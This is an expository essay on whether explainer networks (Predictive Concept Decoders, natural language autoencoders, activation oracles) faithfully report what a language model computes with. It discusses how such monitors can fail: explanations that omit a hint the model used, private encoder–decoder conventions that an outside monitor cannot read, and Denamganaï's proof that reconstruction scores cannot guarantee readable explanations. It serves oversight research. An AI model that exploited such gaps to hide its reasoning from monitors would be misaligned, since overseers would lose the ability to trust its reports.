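# Whether the codes that explainer networks learn reflect the variables of the model they explain

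## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Doing this by hand is slow, so some researchers now train other networks to do it. In one family of these systems, two networks learn together. An encoder compresses the internal state of a language model into a short message, and a decoder, whose only information about that state is the message, predicts what the language model will do or rebuilds the state. The two networks form an explainer pair, the language model they explain is the subject model, and the mapping the pair learns from internal states to messages is its code. People can also read the messages, which consist of concepts with descriptions or of plain English. But a person and the decoder may get different things out of a message, and what either of them gets may not match anything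 the subject model computes with.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) give an example of the difficulty in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Their system, a Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD), passes a list of active concepts from an encoder to a decoder. The subject model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gets a system message containing the sentence "Session data indicates your user has male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user then asks about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The encoder reads the model's state only over the user's question. The decoder has to state whether the model assumes a gender for its user, and which one (the right answer is male). The paper lists two concepts as relevant. One is described as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts", and the other concerns the token "Jeff" in names and place references.

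Neither Luis nor Jeff appears in the conversation. The paper does not print the decoder's reply to this item, but the caption presents the concepts as helping the decoder, so suppose it answers "male". That answer is right, but the stated grounds for it are close to nonsense, except that both are men's names. In the companion example, where the user is female, the descriptions are much more relevant and include "gender", "girl" and "she". What has the code captured in the male case?

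### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given token after a given layer is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The layers also move information between tokens, so activations at a late token hold some information from earlier text. This is the only way the remark about genetic predispositions can have reached an encoder that reads just the user's question.

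A direction in this space is a vector *w* with as many entries as the activation *a*. The dot product *w · a*, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, measures how far the activation extends along *w*. Many researchers suspect that models store high-level concepts as directions, and the standard way to look for one is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations with known labels, say from conversations with male and with female users, and fits *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · a + b* is positive for one group and negative for the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fitted such probes to 2,500 synthetic conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class, as reported in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. In the three largest of their four models, the probes separated the groups almost perfectly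 (an AUC above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the gender probe also responded to first names alone. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) had already reported a rough internal representation of the user's gender in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older relative of the model in the Luis case.

A probe finds only what its maker thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from the few that fit it best. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only the rebuilding, so whether people can interpret the directions has to be checked afterwards. The encoder of a PCD has much the same form. It scores every activation against 32,768 directions, called concepts, and passes on the 16 that score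 highest. The decoder receives only those 16, and this restricted channel is called the bottleneck. Unlike an SAE, a PCD's encoder learns whatever directions help its decoder predict text.

The bottleneck can also be English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which a verbalizer turns an activation into a short text and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

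The dictionary itself holds only numbers, so the label "Luis" comes from a separate language model. After training, this model looks at the passages of web text on which a concept scores highest and describes what they have in common. Neither the encoder nor the decoder uses this description. Researchers grade descriptions with a simulator, another language model that predicts from the description alone where the concept will be active. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note that only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the work that introduced this test. They add that a high score may owe as much to the simulator's own pattern-matching as to the description. A label can also fit the strongest examples and miss the rest. If a direction scores highest on pages about somebody named Luis and moderately on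 any text that involves a man, the labelling model will probably write "the name 'Luis'".

### What makes something a model variable

"What the subject model computes with" needs a stricter definition, and the usual one is causal. A model variable is a quantity that the model represents and uses, so that changing it changes later computation in a predictable way. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), requires that changing the variable in a proposed account of the computation have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

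The carry in addition is a simple example. In 45 + 46, the units make 11, so we write 1 and carry 1, which makes the tens digit 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Suppose a network does this sum and one of its activations holds the carry. If we replace that activation with its counterpart from a problem in which the units do not carry, the network should answer 81, with the tens digit one lower and the units digit unchanged. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, ran such swaps on two- and three-layer networks that they had trained to near-perfect accuracy. Toggling only the carry that decided a digit changed that digit and no other. Control swaps between problems of the same class did not change it.

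The definition requires the output to change in the way the account predicts, because damaging an activation also changes the output. Dictionary entries do not automatically meet this requirement. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods for locating known variables in language models, SAE features did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector, and a method that learns from labelled interventions did best.

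### Present, used and legible

Talk about what a model "knows" often conflates three properties. Information is present if the activation contains it, so that some probe could read it out. It is used if the subject model's computation depends on it. It is legible if a reader outside the explainer pair takes the message to mean it. Use implies presence, because a model cannot use information that its activations do not contain, but no other implication holds among the three.

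They coincide in a case that Šekrst and Geld treat as the best available standard. A researcher asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature with the label "Texas" becomes active before the model answers "Austin", and when the researcher replaces it with a California feature, the model answers "Sacramento". The label tells a stranger what the feature stands for, and the changed answer confirms it. (The features come from a more transparent stand-in network, but the answer is the original model's own.)

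Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that linear probes could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, as it worked through additions, but could not show that the model used them. Dalton transplanted activations between pairs of problems that differed in one carry, chosen so that a single digit of the answer should change. Direct replacement produced the predicted answer in none of 64 test pairs, and a method that learns which part of the activation to swap succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. These results do not prove that the model ignores the carry, because it may store the carry in a more scattered or more curved form than the swaps assumed, or, as Dalton acknowledges, the swaps may have targeted the wrong place.

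A network can also use a quantity that people can't read directly from its activations. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. The networks that succeed store each carry, which can be as large as 30, as an angle on a ring in activation space. In the best network, replacing one activation vector at an intermediate layer changed a middle digit to match a different carry in up to 84% of cases. Results varied between columns, and the vector may hold the column's total including the carry rather than the carry alone. Either way, nobody could recognise a carry by looking at the vector's 256 numbers. The order around the ring became visible only when the researchers plotted many activations together and coloured the points by carry values they already knew.

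Some messages are easy to understand but correspond to nothing in the model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes NLA explanations that are fluent and on theme but contain details untrue of the activation. It cites an evaluation in which nearly every explanation made some claim that the surrounding context directly contradicted. In Denamganaï's own experiments, explanations also left out information that the activation contained. The subject models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint in the prompt. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

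### Three possible answers

In the Luis example, the code may track a model variable. Llama would then represent "the user is male" and use it, and the two concepts would lie close to that direction but have labels that are too narrow. In the models that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, a man's first name moves the activation along the same direction as a plain statement that the user is a man. When they pushed activations along that direction while the model was writing, its guesses at the user's first name shifted from men's names to women's in proportion to the push. Names and gender are linked inside those models and may well be in Llama. If so, an edit along the Luis direction ought to change how Llama treats its user, even when no names are involved.

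Or the code may carry information that is present in the activation but that the model doesn't use. A trace of the phrase "male-pattern" could persist in the activations over the user's question while the model writes the same advice about hormones that it would write for anyone. The decoder would then be wrong about what the model assumes, which was the question, even though it described the text correctly. A probe for gender would still succeed, but edits along its direction would not change the model's behaviour.

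The answer may also come from the explainer pair itself, in one of two ways. The first is a private convention, a use of symbols that only the partner network decodes correctly. Huang and colleagues write that training makes the concepts "legible to whatever decoder is used". If the Luis entry served during training as a signal that a man is involved and "he" is likely to follow, the decoder would interpret it correctly but a human reader would misread it. The signal could still stand for something the subject model uses, in which case only the human's interpretation would be wrong.

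The other way is for the decoder to supply the answer from its own knowledge. It is a copy of the subject model with a small trained adapter, so it can infer a lot from little evidence. It might use the message to reconstruct roughly what text the subject model read, then draw its own conclusion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this problem, text inversion, as the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language. The decoder might also fall back on a default. *What gives you away*, a LessWrong post, reports a gender probe that assigns "male" a probability of 0.94 even for a neutral message; the words "mum of three" lower it only to 0.50. That probe was applied to a subject model and doesn't test a PCD's decoder, but a decoder copied from a language model could easily have the same bias. It would then pick "male"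 whether or not Luis was on the list.

The answer may differ between concepts in the same dictionary, and a single decoder reply may draw on more than one of these sources.

### Why the list needs checking

Huang and colleagues call PCD explanations auditable because each of the decoder's answers traces back to a small set of concepts that a person can inspect. They test this on refusals. When Llama turns down a harmful request, it typically cites the user's safety, but the decoder names legal liability as the reason about half the time. For 48 of 50 such requests, a highly active concept had a description that mentions "legal or formal contexts", which they count as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in the model. But the same description first mentions full stops, and the match is weaker evidence if the concept is active on most prompts of any kind. Even a strong match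 would show only that legal concerns are present, not that Llama refuses because of liability, and Huang and colleagues concede that it is difficult to design an experiment that tests this directly.

A reader who takes the Luis list at face value will reject a correct answer, while one who accepts the answer because Luis is a man's name would have done so even if the model had assumed nothing about its user. Better labels would solve this if the code tracks a model variable, but not if the decoder is guessing, because then its mistakes don't show up in the list.

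Explainers of this kind already inform decisions about real systems. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes using NLAs in the company's pre-release safety tests. Šekrst and Geld say that Anthropic reads the explanations for general themes and looks for corroboration by other methods, but they worry about readers further from the work, such as a regulator who has heard that these texts reveal a model's true thoughts. Such a reader might treat an explanation as the model's own testimony, or take the absence of one as clearing the model of wrongdoing.

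## How an encoder and a decoder learn a shared code

An entry like "Luis" gets its meaning during training. A direction in a PCD's dictionary starts with no particular meaning and acquires one only because some messages help the decoder more than others. An NLA starts from ordinary English, but training also shifts its texts towards whatever helps the reconstructor. The training objective determines what counts as help, and neither system's objective is to describe the variables that the subject model computes with.

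### From an activation to sixteen concepts

Huang and colleagues take activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, near the middle of its 32 layers. The encoder computes

E(a) = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

W₁ has 32,768 rows, one for each concept. Multiplying it by the activation *a* gives each concept a score, the dot product of its row with *a*, and *b* shifts each score by a learned constant. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero. W₂, which has one column for each concept, then turns the scores back into a vector of 4,096 numbers by adding the 16 active columns, each multiplied by its score. If only two concepts were active, with scores of 3 and 1, the decoder would receive three times the first concept's column plus the second's.

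Each concept therefore has a row in W₁, which determines when it becomes active, and a column in W₂, which the decoder receives. The written label describes only the row, because the labelling model works from the passages on which the concept scores highest. A list of labels also leaves out the scores, which are part of the message.

The decoder is a second copy of Llama with a low-rank adapter. The original weights stay fixed, and training learns a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. E(a) enters at layer 0 in place of ordinary word vectors, so the decoder can process it much like extra words in its prompt. The decoder gets one such vector for every token the encoder covers. E(a) carries much less information than the original activation. Specifying 16 concepts out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits, plus whatever information the scores add, while the activation's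 4,096 numbers take 65,536 bits at 16 bits each.

### Pretraining on web text

The two networks learn together on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each training passage consists of three consecutive segments of 16 tokens. Llama reads the passage, the encoder compresses Llama's activations over the middle segment, and the decoder has to predict the last one. (A chat header precedes every passage, so Llama processes the web text as if a user had typed it.) If *m* is the message and s₁ to s₁₆ are the tokens of the last segment, the loss is

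L = − [log p(s₁ | m) + log p(s₂ | s₁, m) + … + log p(s₁₆ | s₁ … s₁₅, m)]

where *p* is the probability that the decoder gives to each token, given the message and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

Suppose the middle segment of a recipe ends with an instruction to leave the dough somewhere warm, and the page continues "for an hour". Without a message, the decoder has no information to indicate that the passage is about bread. A message that conveys "recipe" and "a length of time comes next" makes "for an hour" much more likely and so lowers the loss. The gradient then passes back through the decoder's adapter, W₂ and W₁, and training adjusts all three at once. If a concept becomes active on men's names by chance, the decoder can learn to give "he" a higher probability after it. Training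 then favours an encoder that activates the same concept on other passages in which "he" is likely to follow. This gives the concept a shared use in both networks, without a human reader at any step.

With TopK, only the 16 active concepts affect the prediction, so a concept that never reaches the top 16 gets no training signal from the prediction loss. Without a remedy, a large part of the dictionary goes dead during training. Huang and colleagues add a small auxiliary loss that brings dormant concepts back into use, 500 at a time, after which the prediction loss can train them. They also tried giving all directions the same length, since TopK may favour long ones, and starting with many active concepts and gradually reducing the number, but neither worked well.

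### The target is the text, not the model

The last segment is text from the web page, which may differ from what Llama would have written. Descriptions of the method can obscure this. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post explaining the reasoning behind PCDs, describes the task as predicting a model's behaviour from its activations, and the pretraining data as pairs of activations and outputs.

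On most web text the difference is probably small, because Llama itself learned to predict such text. The two targets diverge where Llama predicts badly. For example, when Llama reads a report of a chess game, its activations might hold a trace of the board position that Llama doesn't use, and it might predict the next move poorly. If the decoder can learn to use the trace, the loss rewards the encoder for passing it on, even though it plays no part in Llama's prediction. Conversely, a mistaken assumption that leads Llama to predict the wrong word is clearly a model variable, but reporting it does little to help the decoder predict the right word.

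Huang and colleagues also tried training with Llama's predictions as the target instead of the actual text. This variant uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Llama's predictions and the decoder's, which is zero when the two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. They expected an improvement, but the interpretability scores of the concepts stopped rising earlier, so they kept the actual text as the target. The comparison used a short training run of 18 million tokens and measured how well the concepts can be described. It is still an open question which of the two codes is closer to Llama's own computation, though the rejected variant's target is better suited to achieving that closeness.

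### The question comes afterwards

After pretraining (72 million tokens for the main system), Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder to answer questions. The decoder now receives a question in plain words along with the message. The fine-tuning data, SynthSys, consists of questions and answers about users' attributes.

The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot select concepts to suit an expected answer. A given activation yields the same 16 concepts whether somebody asks about the user's gender or about a hidden hint. But those concepts may not include the information needed to answer the question, because the encoder learned in pretraining to select concepts that help predict the next few words of web text. At test time, Huang and colleagues therefore also try passing on 32 or 64 concepts, or removing the bottleneck, although the decoder never trained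 on such inputs.

Only the decoder changes during fine-tuning, so it may come to interpret a concept differently while the concept's label stays the same. Huang and colleagues call the decoder a very rough proxy for a human reader. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of their paper is almost identical to the December 2025 one and describes the same architecture.

### From an activation to English and back

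An NLA uses text where a PCD uses concepts, and its decoder rebuilds the activation instead of predicting what comes next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the verbalizer from a copy of the subject model. They give it a fixed prompt containing an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token, and they replace that token's embedding with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, under 500 tokens in all. The scale of the inserted vector matters a good deal. For open models, a length at about the 75th percentile of activations from the same layer works, which is far longer than an ordinary word embedding. They suspect that a vector this long passes through the early layers mostly undisturbed and reaches layers deep enough to process it.

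The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from, typically two-thirds of the way through. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt that asks for a summary of it. Šekrst and Geld point out that the resulting internal state is that of a network that has just read a description, so it still has to be converted into the reconstruction. A learned affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, does this.

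If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The usual summary of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Denamganaï notes that both vectors are normalised to length 1 before the comparison, so only direction counts. The squared distance between them is then 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Suppose the mean activation has length 0.6. The denominator is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and an FVE of 0.75 corresponds to an average squared error of 0.16, or a cosine of 0.92. These quantities don't measure the proportion of an explanation's statements that are true. An explanation could reach a cosine of 0.92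 with most of its sentences wrong if the remaining words led the reconstructor to produce a vector close to the original in direction.

Denamganaï also observes that the loss compares the reconstruction only with one target activation, not with other candidates. Training therefore does not require an explanation to rule out a similar but false one.

### How the verbalizer learns from a score

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It produces a vector from an explanation, and training adjusts its weights to bring that vector closer to the target. The verbalizer cannot learn this way because choosing words is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass back through, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it with reinforcement learning. Their open models use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several explanations of the same activation and compares them. If four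 explanations lead to cosines of 0.70, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.80, the average is 0.75, and training makes the two that scored above average more likely and the other two less likely.

Both updates happen on every batch, and within a step the reconstructor acts as a fixed scorer. A PCD's encoder gets a precise correction for each of its directions, but a verbalizer gets only one score for a whole text. If an explanation contains one useful phrase and three invented details, a good score makes all four more likely. The invented details tend to disappear only if, over many samples, texts without them score higher.

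According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an essay on the method, the verbalizer's reward is the negative logarithm of the squared error, minus a penalty on the KL divergence between its current word probabilities and those it had at the start of reinforcement learning. The penalty discourages the verbalizer from abandoning its original way of writing. The logarithm is left over from experiments on Gemma-3-27B, where a few unusually long activations distorted the error. After normalisation removed that problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried training without the logarithm. They informally report slower progress but clearly better writing at the same FVE.

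### English comes from the warm start

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the message to be in English, and some early runs without special preparation drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train both networks on text summaries before training them together. They cut passages of text at random points, record the subject model's activation at the last token, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize the passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

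Claude receives only the text, not the activation. It is asked to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to say what such a model must be "thinking about" at that point. One passage on Korean history breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary lists the need to complete the dynasty's name, the step from the arrests to the next day's cabinet meeting, and the formal style of a chronicle. These are sensible guesses about a model that reads this text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists through the rest of training.

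The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of reinforcement learning steps adds about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, an open NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, reports an FVE of 0.752 on the training data. Scores from different subject models are hard to compare. Among three Claude models, Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout, but its NLA did best on four of five tests of what the explanations convey.

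*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a rerun of the released code on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of the documents. The FVE was 0.61 after the warm start and 0.70 after reinforcement learning. In that run, most of the ability to rebuild activations came from the warm start on Claude's summaries, before the two networks had trained together.

The same post tests whether this inheritance survives reinforcement learning. The experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's descriptions. After the warm start the verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence, but it vanished within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. An explanation in this set-up has at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without giving the reconstructor any information. Reinforcement learning is much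 better at removing such text than at removing false text that varies with the activation, and a warm start on deliberately false descriptions had a lasting effect.

### An independent version and a newer recipe

Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The subject model is Qwen3-8B, both networks are low-rank adaptations of it, and the text has at most 128 tokens. For the warm start, the text-writing network trains on about 50,000 examples that ask it to answer questions about activations or predict the surrounding tokens, rather than on summaries by a stronger model. Training then continues with 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four descriptions per activation and a KL penalty that compares the output with that of untuned Qwen3-8B.

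The reconstructions reach a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description at the token "She" is about someone named Sarah giving away marbles. It keeps the structure of the event but changes the details, evidently without losing much reward. Chalnev concludes that the method rewards any text that puts the second network into a similar state, and that a word-for-word copy of the original prompt would do this almost perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit copying by taking activations from contexts longer than the maximum explanation length, although their explanations still sometimes contain sentences quoted from the context.

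Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, changed both the input and the reward. Their verbalizer for Qwen3-8B receives activations from 28 layers at the current token, plus a learned summary of earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer-24 activation. The verbalizer therefore earns a reward for mentioning information from layer 10 only if doing so helps to rebuild the layer-24 activation.

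For the last 50 iterations, Bazzani and Mossing also use a language model to judge the explanations, rewarding claims that are verifiably true and penalizing claims that are verifiably false. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged, presumably because a vague claim is hard to mark as false. The judge can assess claims about the text, but it has no ground truth for claims about the model's own processing.

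Their results over 500 iterations suggest that improving reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more useful to an auditor. Scores on all of their tests improved in the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but explanations became less likely to name a plausible technique for a maths problem that the model had just solved without writing out its steps, and less informative about when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing think that details that help reconstruction more may displace details that help it little. Other scores, such as how often explanations reveal a secret word, kept rising for most of training, so longer training doesn't make every score worse.

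### Decoders without a learned bottleneck

A decoder can also work from the activation itself. In LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, the decoder is a language model that learns to answer questions about activations. The activations are taken from conversations whose relevant properties the researchers already know. In one training example, a user asks the assistant to build a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The decoder has to answer how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions such paradoxes.

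Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles. In *Activation Oracles* they add classification questions and the label-free task of predicting the text around an activation, and find that the greater variety of tasks improves the answers. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token. After the second layer, the activation *h* is rescaled to the length of the state *r* at that token's position and added to it, so that *r* becomes r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖. The oracle then generates its answer like any other language model.

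A PCD without its bottleneck has the same architecture as LatentQA and differs only in its training. The bottleneck gives people an intermediate message to inspect, but the encoder and decoder could develop a private convention for it. An activation oracle avoids this risk because it has no encoder that adapts to the decoder, and the form of the subject model's activations was fixed before the decoder was trained. But it also produces no intermediate message, so anyone who doubts an answer has only the answer itself to examine.

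The question put to an oracle can influence the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their verbalizers and found that simple rewordings shifted test scores by about 10% in either direction. They prefer unprompted explanations as evidence because an oracle asked whether the user is Russian can simply guess. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, which oracles learn because most of their training consists of predicting nearby tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles* addresses this with training data that oracles cannot master by text inversion and with text that the subject model wrote, and reports modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

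The objectives compare as follows.

| Training stage | What the decoder receives | What the objective rewards | What it never checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD, pretraining | 16 concepts per token, with their scores | A high probability for the text that actually follows | Whether the subject model uses the information, or would have written that text; whether people can interpret the concepts |
| PCD, fine-tuning | The same kind of message and a question | The answer given in the dataset | Whether the answer follows from the concepts as labelled |
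| NLA, warm start | A summary by Claude | Reproducing the summary from the activation, and the activation from the summary | Whether the summary describes anything the subject model represents |
| NLA, reinforcement learning | A short English text | A reconstruction close to one target activation, in wording close to that of the warm start | Whether the statements are true; whether they exclude similar but false accounts; whether the subject model uses what they describe |
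| NLA, final phase in Bazzani and Mossing | A short English text | The same, plus claims that a judge can verify | Whether claims about the model's own processing are true |
| LatentQA and activation oracles | The whole activation and a question | A known answer or, for oracles, also the text near the activation | Whether the answer reflects the model's computation or an inference from recovered text |

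## What the training objectives leave undetermined

An NLA could write "copyright" wherever it now writes "trademark", and vice versa. If its reconstructor swapped the two words back before reading, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a lawyer reading the explanations would misunderstand every case that involved either word.

Denamganaï proves this for every possible change of convention. Write V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and *h* for an activation. Let σ be any bijection on the texts that V can write, which means a rule that replaces each text with another and never sends two texts to the same place. An inverse rule σ⁻¹ then restores the originals. Now build a second pair, whose verbalizer writes σ(V(h)) and whose reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ to that text before reading it. Its reconstruction is

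R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

which is the same vector as before, for every activation. The FVE, the cosine and any other score that depends only on the activation and its reconstruction must therefore come out the same for both pairs.

An outside reader doesn't apply σ⁻¹. Denamganaï states in a companion proposition that a monitor does exactly as well with the relabelled text as it would with the original text if the meanings of the words were scrambled in the same way. If σ swaps each true claim with a false competitor, the monitor will favour the false one. If σ is random, the monitor learns nothing from the text. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn anything from the explanations.

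Real training leaves less freedom than this. The proof covers only the reconstruction score, and swapping "trademark" and "copyright" would incur the verbalizer's KL penalty. But that penalty ties the words to Claude's summaries of the text, not to anything the subject model computes, and a large enough gain in reconstruction can outweigh it. The reconstructor must also be a network that training can find, which rules out most ciphers. Denamganaï accepts that good reconstruction and usefulness to a reader may go together among the NLAs that training produces. But an NLA can also reconstruct well without being useful to a reader. Zhang and Turner started one from implausible descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6%.

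### Relabelling concepts

A PCD's weights are similarly underdetermined. Swapping two rows of W₁, along with their constants in *b* and their columns in W₂, doesn't change the vector the decoder receives. Neither does doubling W₁ and *b* and halving W₂. Rescaling only one concept this way can change the vector, because doubling its row makes that concept reach the top 16 more often.

These changes don't harm a human reader, because each label stays with its row when the row moves. A change would do so only if it produced a different dictionary, whose rows respond to different things but give the decoder equally useful messages.

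The design rules out many such dictionaries. Each concept responds to one weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the encoder cannot map every set of 16 concepts to an arbitrary other set. Sparsity rules out most mixtures, because a state that takes 16 concepts to express would take nearly all of the concepts if they were replaced with random blends of one another, and the encoder can use only 16. The decoder is Llama with a low-rank correction, so the columns of W₂ have to be vectors that a lightly adapted Llama can process. But that last restriction applies to what the decoder receives and does little to constrain which states of the subject model each row groups together. The encoder can still divide up the same information in different ways.

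### Two variables and three concepts

Suppose the subject model uses two binary variables, A and B, each on for 10% of tokens, independently of the other. Then both are on for 1% of tokens, only A for 9%, only B for 9%, and neither for 81%.

Suppose a model has two independent variables, A and B, each on for 10% of tokens. A dictionary with one concept for each variable has an average of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 active concepts per token. Another dictionary has three concepts, "A without B", "B without A" and "both", at most one of which is active at a time. Its average is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19. An objective that rewards sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, although the model has no variable called "A without B". The advantage is small here because A and B rarely coincide. If B were on for 90% of the tokens where A is on, and each were still on for 10% of all tokens, the averages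 would be 0.20 and 0.11.

A linear encoder with TopK can produce the second code. Suppose *a* and *b* are 1 when the variables are on and 0 when off, and the message can hold one concept.

| State | Score a − b | Score b − a | Score a + b − 0.5 | What the decoder receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | "A without B" |
| B only | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | "B without A" |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | "both" |
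| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Nothing, because the highest score is 0 |

With one concept per variable, the scores are *a* and *b*. When both variables are on, the scores tie at 1, only one concept gets the slot, and the decoder cannot detect that the other variable is also on. Of these two codes, only the one that mixes the variables lets the decoder identify this state. A third code needs just one concept, with the score *a* + 2*b*, which is 1, 2 or 3 in the three active states. A decoder could learn to distinguish these states by the size of the score.

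A PCD always has 16 slots and isn't penalized for using them, so the average number of active concepts doesn't matter in itself. The limit matters because, whenever more than 16 things are worth reporting, a concept that covers two of them frees a slot for something else.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, makes this argument about SAEs and points out that the encoder needs negative weights, like the −b above, to keep the concept for A inactive when B is also on. In Till's version, the model has a third, rarer variable and the dictionary has only three entries, so the entry for the combination can leave none for the rare variable. Till suggests this is why large SAEs contain hundreds of entries for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical or physics writing.

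The evidence from trained networks is suggestive. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) reported the effect on synthetic data, but one of its authors later conceded that the true features of the first dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE had not combined anything. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a larger version of the two-variable case. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE may learn six entries, but a large one can learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and then needs only one active entry per object. They also trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of SAEs for GPT-2, an early language model, and found that an entry for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the entry can be divided,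 but it doesn't settle whether GPT-2 computes with a variable for Einstein, with the parts, or with both.

### When data determine the variables

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if all solutions that fit the data equally well agree on it, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the entries. The best-known negative result on identifiability in machine learning comes from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). If z₁ and z₂ are independent and standard normal, then so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The second pair could therefore have generated any data that the first could, even though each of its members mixes z₁ and z₂. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent continuous variables, so unlabelled data alone cannot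 identify the right variables. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

*Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of this problem for messages. A sender calls a red square *aa*, a red circle *ba*, a green square *ab* and a green circle *bb*, so the first letter gives the shape and the second the colour. If the two circles exchange names, the second letter no longer gives the colour but separates red squares and green circles from green squares and red circles. That is an odd property, but the new language encodes it as regularly as the old one encoded colour. If all four objects are equally common, their frequencies give no reason to prefer either description.

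These theorems don't rule out recovering the variables under further assumptions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) notes that the variables become identifiable if the function that mixes them is restricted, for instance to a linear one, or if their distribution meets extra conditions. Kuciński and colleagues prove that adding noise to the messages makes the orderly languages the best ones, provided the loss counts errors in colour and shape separately. But defining such a loss requires a list of the variables, which researchers lack for a language model.

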